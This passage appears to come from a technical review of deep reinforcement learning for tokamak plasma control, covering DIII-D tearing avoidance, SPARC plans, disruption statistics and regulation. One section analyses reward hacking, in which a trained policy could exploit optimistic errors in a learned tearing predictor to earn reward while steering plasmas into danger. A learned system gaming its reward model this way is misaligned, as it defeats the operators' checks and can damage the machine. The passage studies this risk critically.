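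The statistics in the table are for these newer policies. The policies kept the plasma's centre within about 0.7 cm of its target in most cases, but the X-point's height was off by about 4 cm. The figures cover only the last 100 ms of each run, so they exclude the moments after the takeover, when a difficult hand-over would show.

For HL-3, Wu and colleagues used a neural network as the simulator. They trained it on records of past discharges, and it runs much faster than a simulator that solves the physics equations. A policy trained in 22 minutes on one consumer graphics card, which is less than the 30 minutes within which the ITER reactor may need new settings after a discharge. Small errors compound in this kind of simulator too, so during training the researchers fed it a mixture of real data and its own predictions.

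A learned simulator is limited by the records it is trained on. When the team trained it on discharges of 300 to 600 kA and used it to predict one at 700 kA, its estimate of the plasma current was off by 153 kA. Adding two to four discharges at 700 kA to the training data removed about 90% of the average error. The records also came from a machine under PID control, so they may lack unusual combinations of commands that a new policy could issue.

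Xing and colleagues gave their policy a narrower job. It reads the plasma's height Z and sets the voltage of the vertical control coil, with the reward

r = |Z before the step| − |Z after the step|

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the first |Z| minus the last, so a smooth return to the centre and an oscillating one would receive the same total. Discounting gives a higher total to the path that gets close sooner.

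Of these experiments, only this one compared a policy with the existing controller within the same discharges. The PID controller ran from 450 to 550 ms and the policy from 550 to 650 ms. Both kept the average error to a few millimetres, and the policy used less voltage in all seven discharges. If each were equally likely to use less voltage in a given discharge, the probability of the policy doing so in all seven would be 1 in 128. But the policy always ran second, so a steady change in the plasma over those 200 ms could also explain the result.

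The comparison also does not show whether the policy would stop the large swings that make EXL-50U's operators want better vertical control. Some plasmas swing by about 5 cm under PID. A regular swing of that size has an average error of about 16 mm, far more than PID had in most of the seven discharges. In one discharge the policy kept controlling the plasma after 650 ms, as the plasma current fell, and the plasma drifted from the centre and oscillated more.

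Researchers have applied the method to other machines. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) cites a 2024 paper on DRL for the French tokamak WEST. *Reinforcement Learning Based Plasma Shape Control via Isoflux scheme on superconductor tokamak* reports that a policy kept the magnetic flux error at the boundary within 10⁻³ Wb and the field error within 2 × 10⁻⁴ T despite magnetic disturbances. These errors cannot be compared directly with errors in centimetres, because the distance they represent depends on how steeply the field varies at the boundary.

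### How the teams protected the machines

Most of the protection came from limiting what the policy could do and for how long. On TCV, DIII-D and EXL-50U, a conventional controller ran the plasma first, and the policy took over at a set time. The TCV team also removed the randomness used for exploration and ran automated tests to confirm that every compiled network met its 50-microsecond deadline.

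The policy on EXL-50U could not request more than 180 V in either direction, whatever its network calculated. But TCV's limit on coil current was part of the training, which ended an episode when the policy exceeded the limit. This strongly discouraged breaches, but the policy could still exceed the limit in an unfamiliar state. A voltage limit does not replace a current limit, because the current in a coil can keep rising under a constant, permitted voltage.

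Degrave and colleagues state that their policies are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions. For a tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions, they recommend a separate protection layer, such as an interlock or a simpler fallback controller. Subbotin and colleagues suggest treating any plasma outside the range used in training as a failure and starting the protection system. This is sensible, but it requires a monitor that detects when the plasma has left that range. Temperature and pressure are seldom available in real time, so the teams trained their policies to work without them.

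None of the papers on TCV, DIII-D and EXL-50U estimates how often a policy loses control of the plasma, though this matters more for protecting a machine than a few millimetres of accuracy. On EXL-50U, ten takeovers without a loss of control would leave a 95% upper bound of 26% on the chance of losing control in each takeover. Under the existing controllers, about 29% of complete discharges ended in a vertical disruption, but a complete discharge lasts far longer than the 100 or 200 ms for which the policy ran. The experiments are therefore much too small to show whether the policy makes disruptions rarer.

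The same papers give no stability margin on the real machine, and Degrave and colleagues leave analysing robustness to future work. The papers also don't test what happens if a sensor fails partway through a discharge. Two of the DIII-D policies used fewer sensors than the others, but each had been trained with its own fixed set. The policies stopped controlling the plasma at planned times or when the discharge ended, so nobody has shown that a conventional controller could recover a plasma that a policy was failing to control.

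### Learned parts inside a conventional controller

A team can also keep the feedback loops and use a network only for the calculation that is too slow. Ross and colleagues trained networks on about 1.7 million simulated plasmas to predict seven shape parameters from the coil currents and the state of the plasma. The networks' derivatives give the sensitivity matrix S quickly enough to update the virtual circuits throughout a discharge, so engineers no longer have to choose a few reference plasmas and switching times in advance.

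A mistake by such a network is easier to contain. Suppose that coil A in the earlier two-coil example actually moves the inner edge by 1.2 cm per kA instead of 1 cm. A request to move only the outer edge would then also move the inner edge by 0.13 cm, which the feedback loop would detect and correct. Engineers can also compare each new virtual circuit with one calculated in advance and reject it if the two differ too much. A large error could still make the loop unstable, and the controller depends on a good reconstruction of the shape. The evidence so far comes from calculated plasmas, and the team is still working towards use on the machine.

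The Chinese tokamak EAST already combines the two approaches. Xing and colleagues report that a neural network there estimates how the plasma responds to the coils and retunes a conventional controller of the plasma's vertical position during the discharge. The controller is a linear quadratic regulator, which calculates its gains from an explicit model by weighing position error against control effort, so engineers can inspect both the estimated response and the resulting gains.

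*An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) goes further but still does not use reinforcement learning. The inverse problem in its title is to find the coil currents that would produce a desired plasma. The paper reports precise shaping in experiments on TCV, with more flexibility than the usual planning tools, and shows in simulation that one network can control many different shapes.

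The best argument for DRL in magnetic control has been that one method can produce a controller for almost any plasma shape without months of expert design. Putting a learned component inside a conventional control loop offers some of the same flexibility and leaves less to prove about the network in a safety case. None of the experiments on TCV, DIII-D or EXL-50U has shown that a DRL policy holds a plasma more accurately or more reliably than a well-tuned conventional controller, so the learned component is easier to justify for routine shapes. DRL has more to offer for unusual configurations, such as TCV's pair of separate plasmas, where a conventional controller would need extensive new design work.

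## Avoiding tearing instabilities on DIII-D

A controller can hold a plasma in the right shape and still lose it, because some instabilities start inside the plasma. One of them, the tearing instability, is the main cause of disruptions in the operating conditions planned for ITER. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to steer plasmas away from this instability and tested the policy on DIII-D. They had no fast simulator of tearing, so they trained the policy against a neural network that predicts it. This made the project feasible, but the policy may have learned to exploit the network's errors.

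### How tearing starts and why pressure matters

Magnetic field lines in a tokamak wind around the ring both the long way and the short way. The safety factor q is the number of long turns a line makes for each short one. Where q is exactly 2, a line closes on itself after two long turns and one short one, so a small disturbance can reinforce itself. Because the plasma has some electrical resistance, field lines there can break and reconnect as separate loops, called magnetic islands.

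Heat travels easily along field lines, so an island evens out the pressure between its hotter inner side and its cooler outer side. Differences in pressure drive part of the plasma's current, called the bootstrap current. Inside the island, where the pressure is now flat, this current disappears, and its absence makes the island grow. At higher pressure there is more bootstrap current to lose, so a smaller disturbance can start the growth. Turning down the heating does not always help, because in some conditions lower pressure also destabilises the plasma.

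A growing island can stop rotating and lock to the vessel wall, and a disruption often follows. This is more likely under ITER's planned conditions because the plasma will rotate slowly and q near its edge (q₉₅) will be about 3, which puts the q = 2 surface close to the wall. Designers accept the risk of a low q₉₅ because fusion gain is proportional to β_N/q₉₅², where β_N is a normalised measure of plasma pressure. Lowering q₉₅ from 4 to 3 at the same β_N raises the gain by a factor of about 1.8.

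### A predictor in place of a simulator

Seo and colleagues first trained a network on past DIII-D discharges, which they had labelled as stable or tearing from magnetic sensor signals. The network takes the plasma's profiles (how quantities such as temperature vary from centre to edge) and the actuator settings. It predicts β_N and a "tearability" T between 0 and 1, both 25 ms ahead.

The policy takes as input five profiles at 33 points each: electron density, electron temperature, rotation, q and pressure. It outputs the total power of the neutral beams, which heat the plasma with fast atoms, and the upper triangularity, which is how strongly D-shaped the plasma's upper half is. DIII-D's conventional control system turns these outputs into coil currents and a power for each of eight beams. It also keeps q₉₅ near 3 and the beams' torque at or below 1 Nm.

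For each training step, the program drew a set of profiles at random from the recorded discharges. The policy chose its two settings, and the predictor estimated the result. The predictor outputs no new profiles, so training could not follow a discharge any further. Prediction errors therefore could not compound from step to step, as they can in HL-3's learned simulator, but the policy also could not learn that a setting which looks good now may cause trouble a second later.

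### What the reward pays for

With a threshold k, the reward is

R = β_N if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

The table applies this formula to four possible actions with invented predictions.

| Predicted result | Reward, k = 0.2 | Reward, k = 0.5 | Reward, k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β_N = 1.7, T = 0.10 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| β_N = 2.0, T = 0.40 | −0.20 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| β_N = 2.3, T = 0.65 | −0.45 | −0.15 | 2.3 |
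| β_N = 2.5, T = 0.80 | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.10 |

A policy trained with k = 0.2 should choose the first action, and one trained with k = 0.7 the third. Above the threshold, pressure does not affect the reward, so the policy gains only by lowering T. Below it, risk does not affect the reward, so with k = 0.7 the policy has no reason to prefer T = 0.10 to T = 0.65 at the same pressure. Since pressure and risk usually rise together, the action with the highest reward tends to lie just under the threshold, where a small prediction error can make a dangerous plasma appear safe.

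### What happened in the discharges

The text of the paper describes two reference discharges and four under the policy.

| Discharge | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 193266 | Conventional, β_N target 1.7 | Stable |
| 193273 | Conventional, β_N target 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| 193277 | Policy, k = 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 s, then disruption |
| 193280 | Policy, k = 0.5 | No disruptive instability before the planned end |
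| 193281 | Policy, k = 0.7 | No disruptive instability before the planned end |
| 193282 | Policy, with 1.8 MW of radiofrequency heating | Loss of plasma current control at 3.1 s, later disruption |

The most cautious policy failed because it could not reduce the beam power below a minimum set by the operators. They had set this minimum because a plasma with too little heating drops out of its high-confinement state. The predictor gave about 300 ms of warning before the disruption, and the policy tried to reduce the power, but it was already at the minimum. Training had not included this limit. A policy trained with it might have learned to stay far enough above the minimum to leave room for a reduction, or to rely more on adjusting the plasma's shape.

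In discharge 193281, T stayed around 0.7 from 3.5 s onwards. If T were an independent probability of tearing in each 25 ms interval, a plasma at 0.7 would have about a 10⁻²¹ chance of surviving one second. T is better treated as a risk score whose useful threshold has to be found by experiment.

Seo and colleagues attribute the fault in discharge 193282 to an accidental loss of plasma current control, not to the policy. That is a good reason not to count the fault as a failure to avoid tearing, but it still counts towards how often plasmas disrupt while the policy is running.

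These numbers are far too small to establish reliability. The two successful discharges alone would leave a 95% upper bound of 78% on the failure rate, and counting only successes biases the estimate in the policy's favour. Two disruptions in four discharges raise the bound to 90%. The discharge numbers are consistent with six discharges under the policy, and two disruptions in six would give a bound of 73%. Even six discharges without a disruption would have left a bound of 39%.

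Seo and colleagues argue that each discharge provides more information than a standard experiment with fixed settings because it contains many control cycles. The cycles do show how the policy responds to changing conditions, but those within one discharge are not independent trials, so they add little to an estimate of the disruption rate.

The comparison with conventional control is also biased. Before the policy was in use, every discharge in the session except 193266 disrupted, and afterwards only two did. But the conventional group includes discharges in which tearing began before the policy could take over, while the policy's group includes only plasmas that survived until the hand-over. All the policy's discharges also came later in the session. The two references do not show how a conventional controller would have done with an intermediate target, such as a β_N of 2.0.

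### How a policy can exploit the predictor's errors

If the predictor is too pessimistic about a setting, the policy avoids that setting and loses some pressure. If the predictor is too optimistic, the setting earns a high reward and training steers the policy towards it, which is reward hacking that exploits errors in a learned model. The settings the policy chooses most often are therefore likely to include more optimistic errors than settings chosen at random.

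Suppose that a perfect predictor would give T = 0.6 for each of ten combinations of beam power and shape, and that k is 0.5. If the real predictor's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.1, each combination has a 16% chance of appearing safe. There is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten appears safe, and the policy earns more reward by choosing one that does. A predictor with an acceptable average error can therefore be wrong most of the time about the actions the policy chooses.

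The danger is greatest where the predictor had few training examples. These came from past discharges, and Seo and colleagues note that the policy changed the upper triangularity much more than operators typically do.

The researchers limited beam power and triangularity to ranges consistent with earlier ITER-like experiments on DIII-D, and used real plasma profiles as the starting points for training. After the experiments, they compared the inputs with the training database and found that they were not far outside its usual range. This check is useful, but it can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values, and it comes too late to stop a discharge. They also recalculated T with the measured temperature or density changed by 10%. On average, the temperature change altered T by about 10% and the density change altered it by about 20%, but the trend in T over time stayed the same. This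 tests the effect of faulty measurements but doesn't show what happens if the predictor is wrong. The reward contains no penalty for uncertain predictions.

Some of the reported results also depend on the predictor used to train the policy. According to the predictor, the policy lowered T in 98.6% of the unstable states in a test on 1,000 recorded plasma states, and T stayed below 0.5 in discharge 193280. Rothstein, Seo and colleagues, in *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers*, report independent evidence from the magnetic sensors, whose signals showed no tearing in the policy-controlled discharge.

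Nothing in these discharges suggests that the policy exploited an error in the predictor. The predictor predicted the instability in discharge 193277, and the plasmas in 193280 and 193281 survived in states it classed as acceptable. But with so few discharges, exploitation could be common and still not have appeared.

### Steering microwaves by a fixed rule

In a later experiment, the Princeton group still used a learned predictor but replaced the trained policy with a simple rule. Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, trained the new predictor on 6,050 DIII-D discharges, 1,476 of them with tearing. It estimates the probability of tearing within a period the user chooses. In tests it ranked a tearing case above a stable one about 85% of the time. At a typical threshold, most of its correct warnings came more than 500 ms before tearing. Redirecting the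 microwave heating and affecting the plasma takes roughly 200 ms.

The microwaves can drive current at the q = 2 surface to replace the bootstrap current that an island would remove. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that switches the first microwave source from its normal target to the q = 2 surface when the estimated probability of a tearing instability exceeds 10%, the second at 20%, and so on. An engineer can read this rule, and no training process has searched for actions whose risk the predictor underestimates. The predictor can still miss an instability.

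The experiment consisted of 11 discharges. The reference plasma tore, but three later discharges in the same conditions did not tear when the microwaves were under automatic control. With only three successes, the upper bound on the failure rate is 63%. Farre-Kaga and colleagues count 9 of the 11 predictions as correct, including those for the three controlled discharges, in which the predictor warned of tearing that did not occur. The controller may have prevented the tearing, but the result would look the same if the warnings were false alarms. Prevention is more plausible because the reference plasma tore in the same conditions.

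Both wrong predictions occurred at a lower plasma current, when a different kind of island triggered the kind that the predictor was trained to predict. None of the predictor's inputs could reveal the triggering island, so a policy trained against this predictor would not have learned to avoid such plasmas, however long it trained.

Farre-Kaga and colleagues also calculated how much each input contributed to the predicted risk. High core electron temperature raised that risk most, while core rotation generally lowered it. Engineers can compare these patterns with known physics, but explaining the predictor's output this way cannot show that it is correct.

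*Tearing mode avoidance using reinforcement learning and classical delta prime stability analysis* proposes calculating Δ′ during the discharge. Δ′ measures how sharply the slope of the magnetic flux changes across a surface such as q = 2, and a positive value means that an island can grow even without a loss of bootstrap current. This physics calculation could provide a separate check because it would not share the errors of a trained network. However, a negative Δ′ does not rule out growth through loss of the bootstrap current, and Farre-Kaga and colleagues say that experiments have not validated this way of assessing stability.

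The rule-based controller runs in PACMAN, the group's software framework for learned predictors and controllers on DIII-D. If an essential measurement is faulty, the controller that needs it sends no command. If two controllers send an actuator conflicting commands, neither goes through. PACMAN also limits the size of every command. Its developers concede that doing nothing is sometimes more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest that a later version could shut the plasma down in a controlled way.

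PACMAN has also run a DRL policy that controls heating. Its developers trained the policy in RAPTOR, a physics simulator, so it could exploit errors in the simulated physics but not errors in a tearing predictor. The framework makes controllers quick to replace. According to *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026), installing the first model took months and the second a couple of days. Frequent retraining helps researchers correct faults, but each version then runs in few discharges.

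### Making the model admit uncertainty

Another defence is to train several predictors and rely on them less where their outputs differ. Suppose five predictors give T values of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70 for one action. The average is 0.46, which is below a threshold of 0.5. But if the designer adds the standard deviation of about 0.15, the result is 0.61 and the action is rejected. This method works only if the outputs differ where they are wrong, and predictors trained on the same discharges can all fail to predict the same kind of island.

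*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (2026) introduces RL4F, a public benchmark for comparing such methods on models learned from DIII-D data. A Chinese news report, 新浪科技's *不上真机，如何评测等离子体控制器* (2026), gives results for six tasks, none of which is tearing avoidance. For electron temperature, MOPO, which penalises uncertain predictions, had an average error of 0.193, compared with 0.240 for PPO. For rotation, MOPO came third with an error of 8.66, behind methods with errors of 8.03 and 8.09. Penalising uncertain predictions therefore helps with some tasks but is not always best.

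The benchmark only partly tests whether policies exploit model errors. Its designers trained a reference model, a set of 25 networks, on about 18,000 real discharges and used it to generate data. The model-based methods learn their own models from these data and train policies in them, and the policies are then tested in the reference model. A policy that exploits errors in its own model should do badly in this test. But if the reference model misrepresents DIII-D, a policy can exploit that error and still score well.

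Researchers can also correct a model with new discharges. *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025) describes a DIII-D test that combined a learned model with a statistical method that uses past results to choose the heating for the next discharge. During a two-hour session, plasmas stayed stable for 3.34 seconds on average. In 61 earlier experiments with similar settings, 47 plasmas tore, and the average time to tearing was 2.42 seconds. If that average covers only the plasmas that tore, it excludes the most stable ones, and the comparison overstates the new method's benefit.

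## From short experiments to power plants: what a learned plasma controller would have to show

When a policy-controlled plasma disrupted on DIII-D, the researchers went on to the next discharge. A disruption in a power plant would be more serious because the plasma would carry far more current and energy. Before using a policy there, developers would need evidence that it rarely causes disruptions and that other systems can limit the damage when it does.

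### What a disruption does to a large machine

A disrupting plasma loses its heat and then its current, typically within milliseconds. The heat can melt the surfaces facing the plasma. The collapsing current induces currents in the surrounding metal, and the magnetic field pushes on these hard enough to strain the structure.

Runaway electrons are a further danger. As the plasma current falls, it induces an electric field that accelerates electrons, while collisions slow them down. The drag from collisions is inversely proportional to the square of an electron's speed, so once the field outweighs the drag, the electron keeps accelerating. According to *Modeling the complete prevention of disruption-generated runaway electron beam formation* (2021), these electrons could form beams of several million amperes.

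Wang, So and colleagues (2024) warn in *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs* that an unmitigated disruption could stop a plant such as ARC for months or longer. ARC is a 400 MW power plant that the US company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) plans to operate in the early 2030s.

Controlling the plasma safely is mainly about protecting the machine, not the public. If a plasma loses the conditions it needs for fusion, the reaction stops, so there is no risk of a meltdown. A plant would still need to limit people's exposure to its radioactive tritium fuel and to metal that neutrons have made radioactive. A disruption could wreck the inside of a tokamak without exposing anyone outside to radiation.

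### How many disruptions a plant could accept

Disruptions become much more common when operators run the plasma at higher performance. On the European tokamak JET, about 3–4% of routine discharges disrupted, according to *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026). In a later high-performance campaign, raising the current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes (MA) increased the rate from about 20% to about 50%.

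One published scenario for ITER allows disruptions in only 1% of discharges at full fusion power and requires 95–99% of those disruptions to be successfully mitigated. That leaves one to five unmitigated disruptions per 10,000 discharges. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a controller meets the 1% limit would take about 300 discharges without a disruption. Showing directly that it meets the limit on unmitigated disruptions would take 6,000 to 30,000 discharges without an unmitigated disruption.

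In *ARC disruption physics and strategy*, Sweeney, Riccardo and colleagues (2026) aim for disruption-free operation of the ARC power plant but design it to withstand one mitigated disruption a day. The plasma should restart within tens of seconds, without interrupting the power output. Unmitigated disruptions must be "rare", a term that the company now building SPARC, a smaller tokamak, will define more precisely after experience with that machine. SPARC should provide relevant evidence, since the predicted loads in ARC are within a factor of two of those in SPARC.

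If ARC had one disruption a day and mitigated 99% of them, it would still have between three and four unmitigated disruptions a year, which is far too many if each one stops the plant for months. For the plant to have only one in ten years, mitigation could fail no more than once in about 3,650 attempts.

Showing that disruptions happen at most once a day would take about three days of plasma operation without one, while the published DRL runs lasted a few seconds at most. The limit also covers disruptions from every cause, including hardware failures, so the controller could account for only some of the disruptions it allows.

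### The layers around a controller

Other systems would protect the machine alongside the policy. MIT researchers, with funding from CFS, are designing a framework that monitors SPARC's risk of disruption and responds to abnormal conditions. Such a system could, for example, reduce the heating or end the discharge early. A simpler safeguard, an interlock, cuts the power when a measurement passes a fixed limit, whatever the controller commands.

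If these layers fail, six valves on SPARC inject a mixture of deuterium and neon to reduce heat loads and the production of runaway electrons. SPARC will also have a passive coil inside the vessel. The disruption itself drives a current through this coil, and the resulting magnetic disturbance should make electrons escape before they can form a beam.

| Layer | Policy failure it could contain | What could defeat it |
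|---|---|---|
| Exception handling | Slow drift towards a limit | A monitor that misjudges the plasma, or too little time |
| Interlock | Excessive coil current or voltage | Permitted commands that destabilise the plasma |
| Gas injection | Loss of control that a predictor detects in time | A late or missing warning |
| Passive coil | Runaway electrons after a disruption | Too weak a magnetic disturbance; it does not remove the heat load |

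*Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* reports that 50–100 ms of warning is enough to end a plasma gracefully. A faulty policy might not leave that much time, since an uncontrolled vertical displacement can double in under a millisecond. A disruption predictor trained on discharges under conventional controllers could also miss the warning signs if a policy creates an unusual plasma. The passive coil avoids both problems because it needs no warning.

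Mitigation is uncertain even when the warning comes in time. *Runaway electron generation in disruptions mitigated by deuterium and noble gas injection* (2025) reports that earlier simulations found no successful settings for ITER, which will inject shattered frozen pellets, when it operates with deuterium and tritium. In an earlier conference abstract on ARC, Sweeney and colleagues reported that gas injection alone might not prevent a runaway electron beam, which could melt the wall millimetres deep. They therefore proposed an optional passive coil for ARC too. Simulations suggest that the coil will work in SPARC, but SPARC has not yet operated.

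Even successful mitigation puts considerable stress on the machine, so Wang and colleagues treat it as a last resort. A developer could reasonably rely on these layers to protect against an occasional policy failure, but not use them to justify a policy that fails often.

### What DeepMind and CFS plan for SPARC

Google DeepMind, which worked on the TCV policies, announced a partnership with CFS in October 2025. Google has also invested in CFS and agreed to buy 200 MW of power from the first ARC plant, so neither company is an independent judge of the work.

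The first part of the partnership is simulation. DeepMind's open-source simulator TORAX calculates how heat, electric current and matter move through the plasma core, something the simulator used for TCV did not do. In Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025), a CFS manager says TORAX has saved his team countless hours setting up and running simulations.

The second part is a search for good operating scenarios before the machine runs. A program uses reinforcement learning or evolutionary search to try many combinations of coil currents, fuelling and heating in the TORAX simulator. Engineers can examine the resulting plan and run it in other simulators before using it.

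The third part, real-time control, needs much stronger evidence. SPARC's exhaust heat will fall on a small area of the wall, and one option is to use magnetic fields to sweep the heat back and forth. In October 2025 DeepMind was investigating whether a policy could learn to distribute the heat. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level* says only that AI "could be used as a component" of SPARC's control system. DeepMind also suggests using reinforcement learning to tune a conventional controller for a particular discharge, which would leave engineers with a controller they can analyse.

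SPARC was about 80% complete at the end of July 2026, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. The chief executive gave no completion date, but the company's marketing chief had said earlier in the year that it would switch the machine on in 2027. No policy has yet controlled a plasma in SPARC because the machine is unfinished. The two announcements include no test results for the heat-control policy.

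### Ramp-downs designed in advance

Operators end a discharge by ramping down the plasma current, which also makes any late disruption less damaging. But the ramp-down can itself cause a disruption. One limit concerns the Greenwald fraction

f = nπa²/I

where n is the plasma's density in units of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, a its minor radius in metres and I its current in MA. Plasmas tend to become unstable as f approaches 1. If f starts at 0.6 and the current halves while the density falls by only 20%, f rises to 0.96 at the same radius. Ramping down more slowly gives the density time to fall, but it also leaves the machine at high current for longer.

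Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to ramp down a simulated SPARC plasma from 8.7 MA to below 2 MA. They argued against putting such a policy straight into the control system. Engineers can instead run the policy in a simulator, record its actions as trajectories (lists of settings fixed in advance), and keep a library of these for different conditions. They can then check every trajectory in a more detailed simulator.

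Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, tried this approach on a real tokamak. Their learned simulator combined neural networks with basic physics. Its equation for the plasma's stored energy W was, in outline,

dW/dt = heating − radiation − W/τ

where τ is how long the plasma holds its energy. A standard type of formula estimated τ, and a network could correct the estimate by at most 25% either way. Partly because of this structure, the model needed only 311 past ramp-downs for training, of which five were incomplete ones from the high-performance plasmas the team wanted to control.

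The reward favoured quickly reaching a current of 40 kA and an energy of 0.5 kJ without breaking limits on the Greenwald fraction and three other quantities linked to instability. The researchers programmed the resulting trajectories into TCV's conventional control system by hand. Two discharges with the old ramp-down had disrupted at about 80 kA and 4 kJ.

The experiment took nine discharges. The first optimised plasma reached both goals before disrupting, but an old software fault had disturbed its shape, and the team spent the next two discharges fixing this. In the fourth, a slight error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall made the vertical instability grow about ten times as fast, and the plasma disrupted.

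The team then added random gap errors to the training. A later discharge had similar errors but no such jump in the growth rate. When the gap was correct, its trajectory was slightly less stable than the earlier one, but it was much less sensitive to errors.

The last five discharges ended at low current and energy. Two of them started at 170 kA instead of 140 kA, and the team had no ramp-down data from that higher current. One of these two also lost its neutral-beam heating and had a tearing instability, neither of which the model included, but it still ended safely.

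The improvement in stored energy was statistically significant, but the improvement in current was significant only without the two debugging discharges (p = 0.024, against 0.12 with them). Wang and colleagues urge caution because the samples were small and tokamaks change over time. Five successes in a row would leave a 95% upper bound of 45% on the failure rate. That bound assumes every trial used the same trajectory, but the team changed the trajectory along the way.

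The optimised trajectories were fairly simple, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a human expert with the same fast simulator might have found similar ones. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the simulator, not from reinforcement learning. A fixed trajectory cannot adjust to unexpected events, so using a library of trajectories would require a reliable way to detect what has gone wrong and select the right trajectory.

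### Mapping where a policy works

A developer also has to state which plasmas a policy works in. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) tests this systematically, entirely in simulation, for the start of a discharge on the Chinese tokamak EAST. The policy takes over a small round plasma that touches the inner wall. It has to raise the current and density, enlarge the plasma and form two X-points, so that the plasma becomes "diverted" and no longer touches the wall. Each run lasts up to 1.2 seconds, and the policy issues a command every millisecond. A conventional controller handles vertical stability.

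As on TCV, the reward is a weighted average of scores between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest scores the most influence. Once the plasma is diverted, the policy gets an extra 1 per step, as much as a perfect score on everything else. Without this bonus, the policy could hold the small plasma steady against the wall instead of diverting it. Around the transition, the policy trained with the bonus stretched the plasma much faster than its targets required.

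The researchers chose 1,024 scenarios that were spread evenly over 11 target quantities, including current, density and several measures of shape.

| Target current | Scenarios | Became diverted | Stayed diverted for at least 0.5 s | Stayed diverted to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200–250 kA | 341 | 100% | 85% | 73% |
| 250–300 kA | 341 | 98% | 84% | 74% |
| 300–350 kA | 342 | 59% | 33% | 28% |
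| All | 1,024 | 86% | 67% | 58% |

Adishchev and colleagues count a run as a success if the plasma becomes diverted, and they describe everything below 300 kA as "reliably reachable". That description is reasonable for reaching the diverted configuration but not for holding it, since more than a quarter of those runs did not stay diverted to the end.

The best predictors of success were the current I and the minor radius a. A run was likely to succeed if

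a > 0.204 I − 37.8

with a in centimetres and I in kA. At 300 kA the plasma needs a radius of about 23.5 cm, and at 350 kA about 34 cm. Failures therefore cluster where a large current has to pass through a small plasma.

Adishchev and colleagues believe that such plasmas may be impossible on EAST without extra heating, for physical or engineering reasons. But the policy might also have failed because it needed more training, and the map doesn't show which explanation is right. One way to find out would be to try some of the failed targets with a conventional controller or another optimiser. A single success would prove that the target is possible in the simulator.

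The map can help an engineer choose scenarios and decide which ones to examine more closely. It could also help define the policy's operating domain, with a monitor that rejects targets outside it. But each scenario ran only once, and always from the same starting plasma. Repeated runs with different starting plasmas and sensor errors would show how easily a success could become a failure.

All of this also depends on the simulator, which the researchers assume to be verified. In the three runs they describe in detail, the safety factor q at the centre of the plasma settled at 0.5 to 0.6. In real tokamaks, an instability called the sawtooth usually rearranges the current once central q falls below 1, which tends to keep q from falling as low as it did in these runs. The simulator may therefore be missing an effect that would change the plasma's behaviour, and the boundary between success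 and failure could be different on EAST. Testing a few scenarios from each side of the simulated boundary on the real machine would be more informative than another thousand simulated runs.

The researchers intend the policy for designing scenarios offline, not for controlling EAST. It misses the X-point targets by about 8 cm, and they expect a conventional controller to do better.

### What regulators ask for

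In February 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed its first rules specifically for fusion machines. They would regulate fusion under the licensing system for radioactive materials, which also covers medical and industrial uses, instead of the system for fission reactors. Foley Hoag's *Fusion Update* (2026) explains that the rules would set radiation dose limits and let developers choose how to meet them. Some states already license fusion machines under agreements with the NRC, and would continue to do so.

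Foley & Lardner's *From Patchwork To Framework* (2026) lists radiation safety programmes, emergency procedures and accounting for tritium and other radioactive products among the contents of an application. It lists no requirement specific to learned controllers. But an applicant would also have to describe the machine and its operating procedures, and that description could include a learned control policy, particularly if the policy's failure might release radioactive material.

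Britain's Energy Act 2023 exempts fusion plants from the nuclear site licence that fission plants need. In England, the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive regulate them instead. The exemption depends on the type of plant, not on how its developers made the control software.

Britain's fission regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has looked at machine learning more directly. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), written for ONR by outside advisers, concludes that the regulator's safety principles are sound but that inspectors would need more guidance to apply them to learned systems. The advice covers nuclear facilities in general and does not bind fusion companies.

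Both countries' rules focus on harm to people and the environment. If a disruption threatens only the machine, the operator pays for the damage and largely decides how much evidence a control policy needs.

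## CAGE Challenge 4: how learned network defenders are trained and scored

Apart from a few tests on real or emulated machines, learned network defenders have run only in simulators, because nobody can train a policy by letting intruders attack a working company network. Security teams automate some responses, but with fixed "playbooks" that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known signature appears. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no organisation that uses a response policy learned by reinforcement learning in production. The evidence for such policies therefore comes mainly from simulator scores. Rice and colleagues audited the scores from CAGE Challenge 4, part of the most widely used series of benchmarks.

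### Network defence as a decision problem

In the usual set-up, a defender protects a simulated network from a scripted attacker while simulated users work on it. At each step the defender gets incomplete information, such as one bit per machine showing whether a monitoring tool has raised an alert. It can then investigate a machine, remove a malicious process, restore the machine from a clean copy, place a decoy or block traffic.

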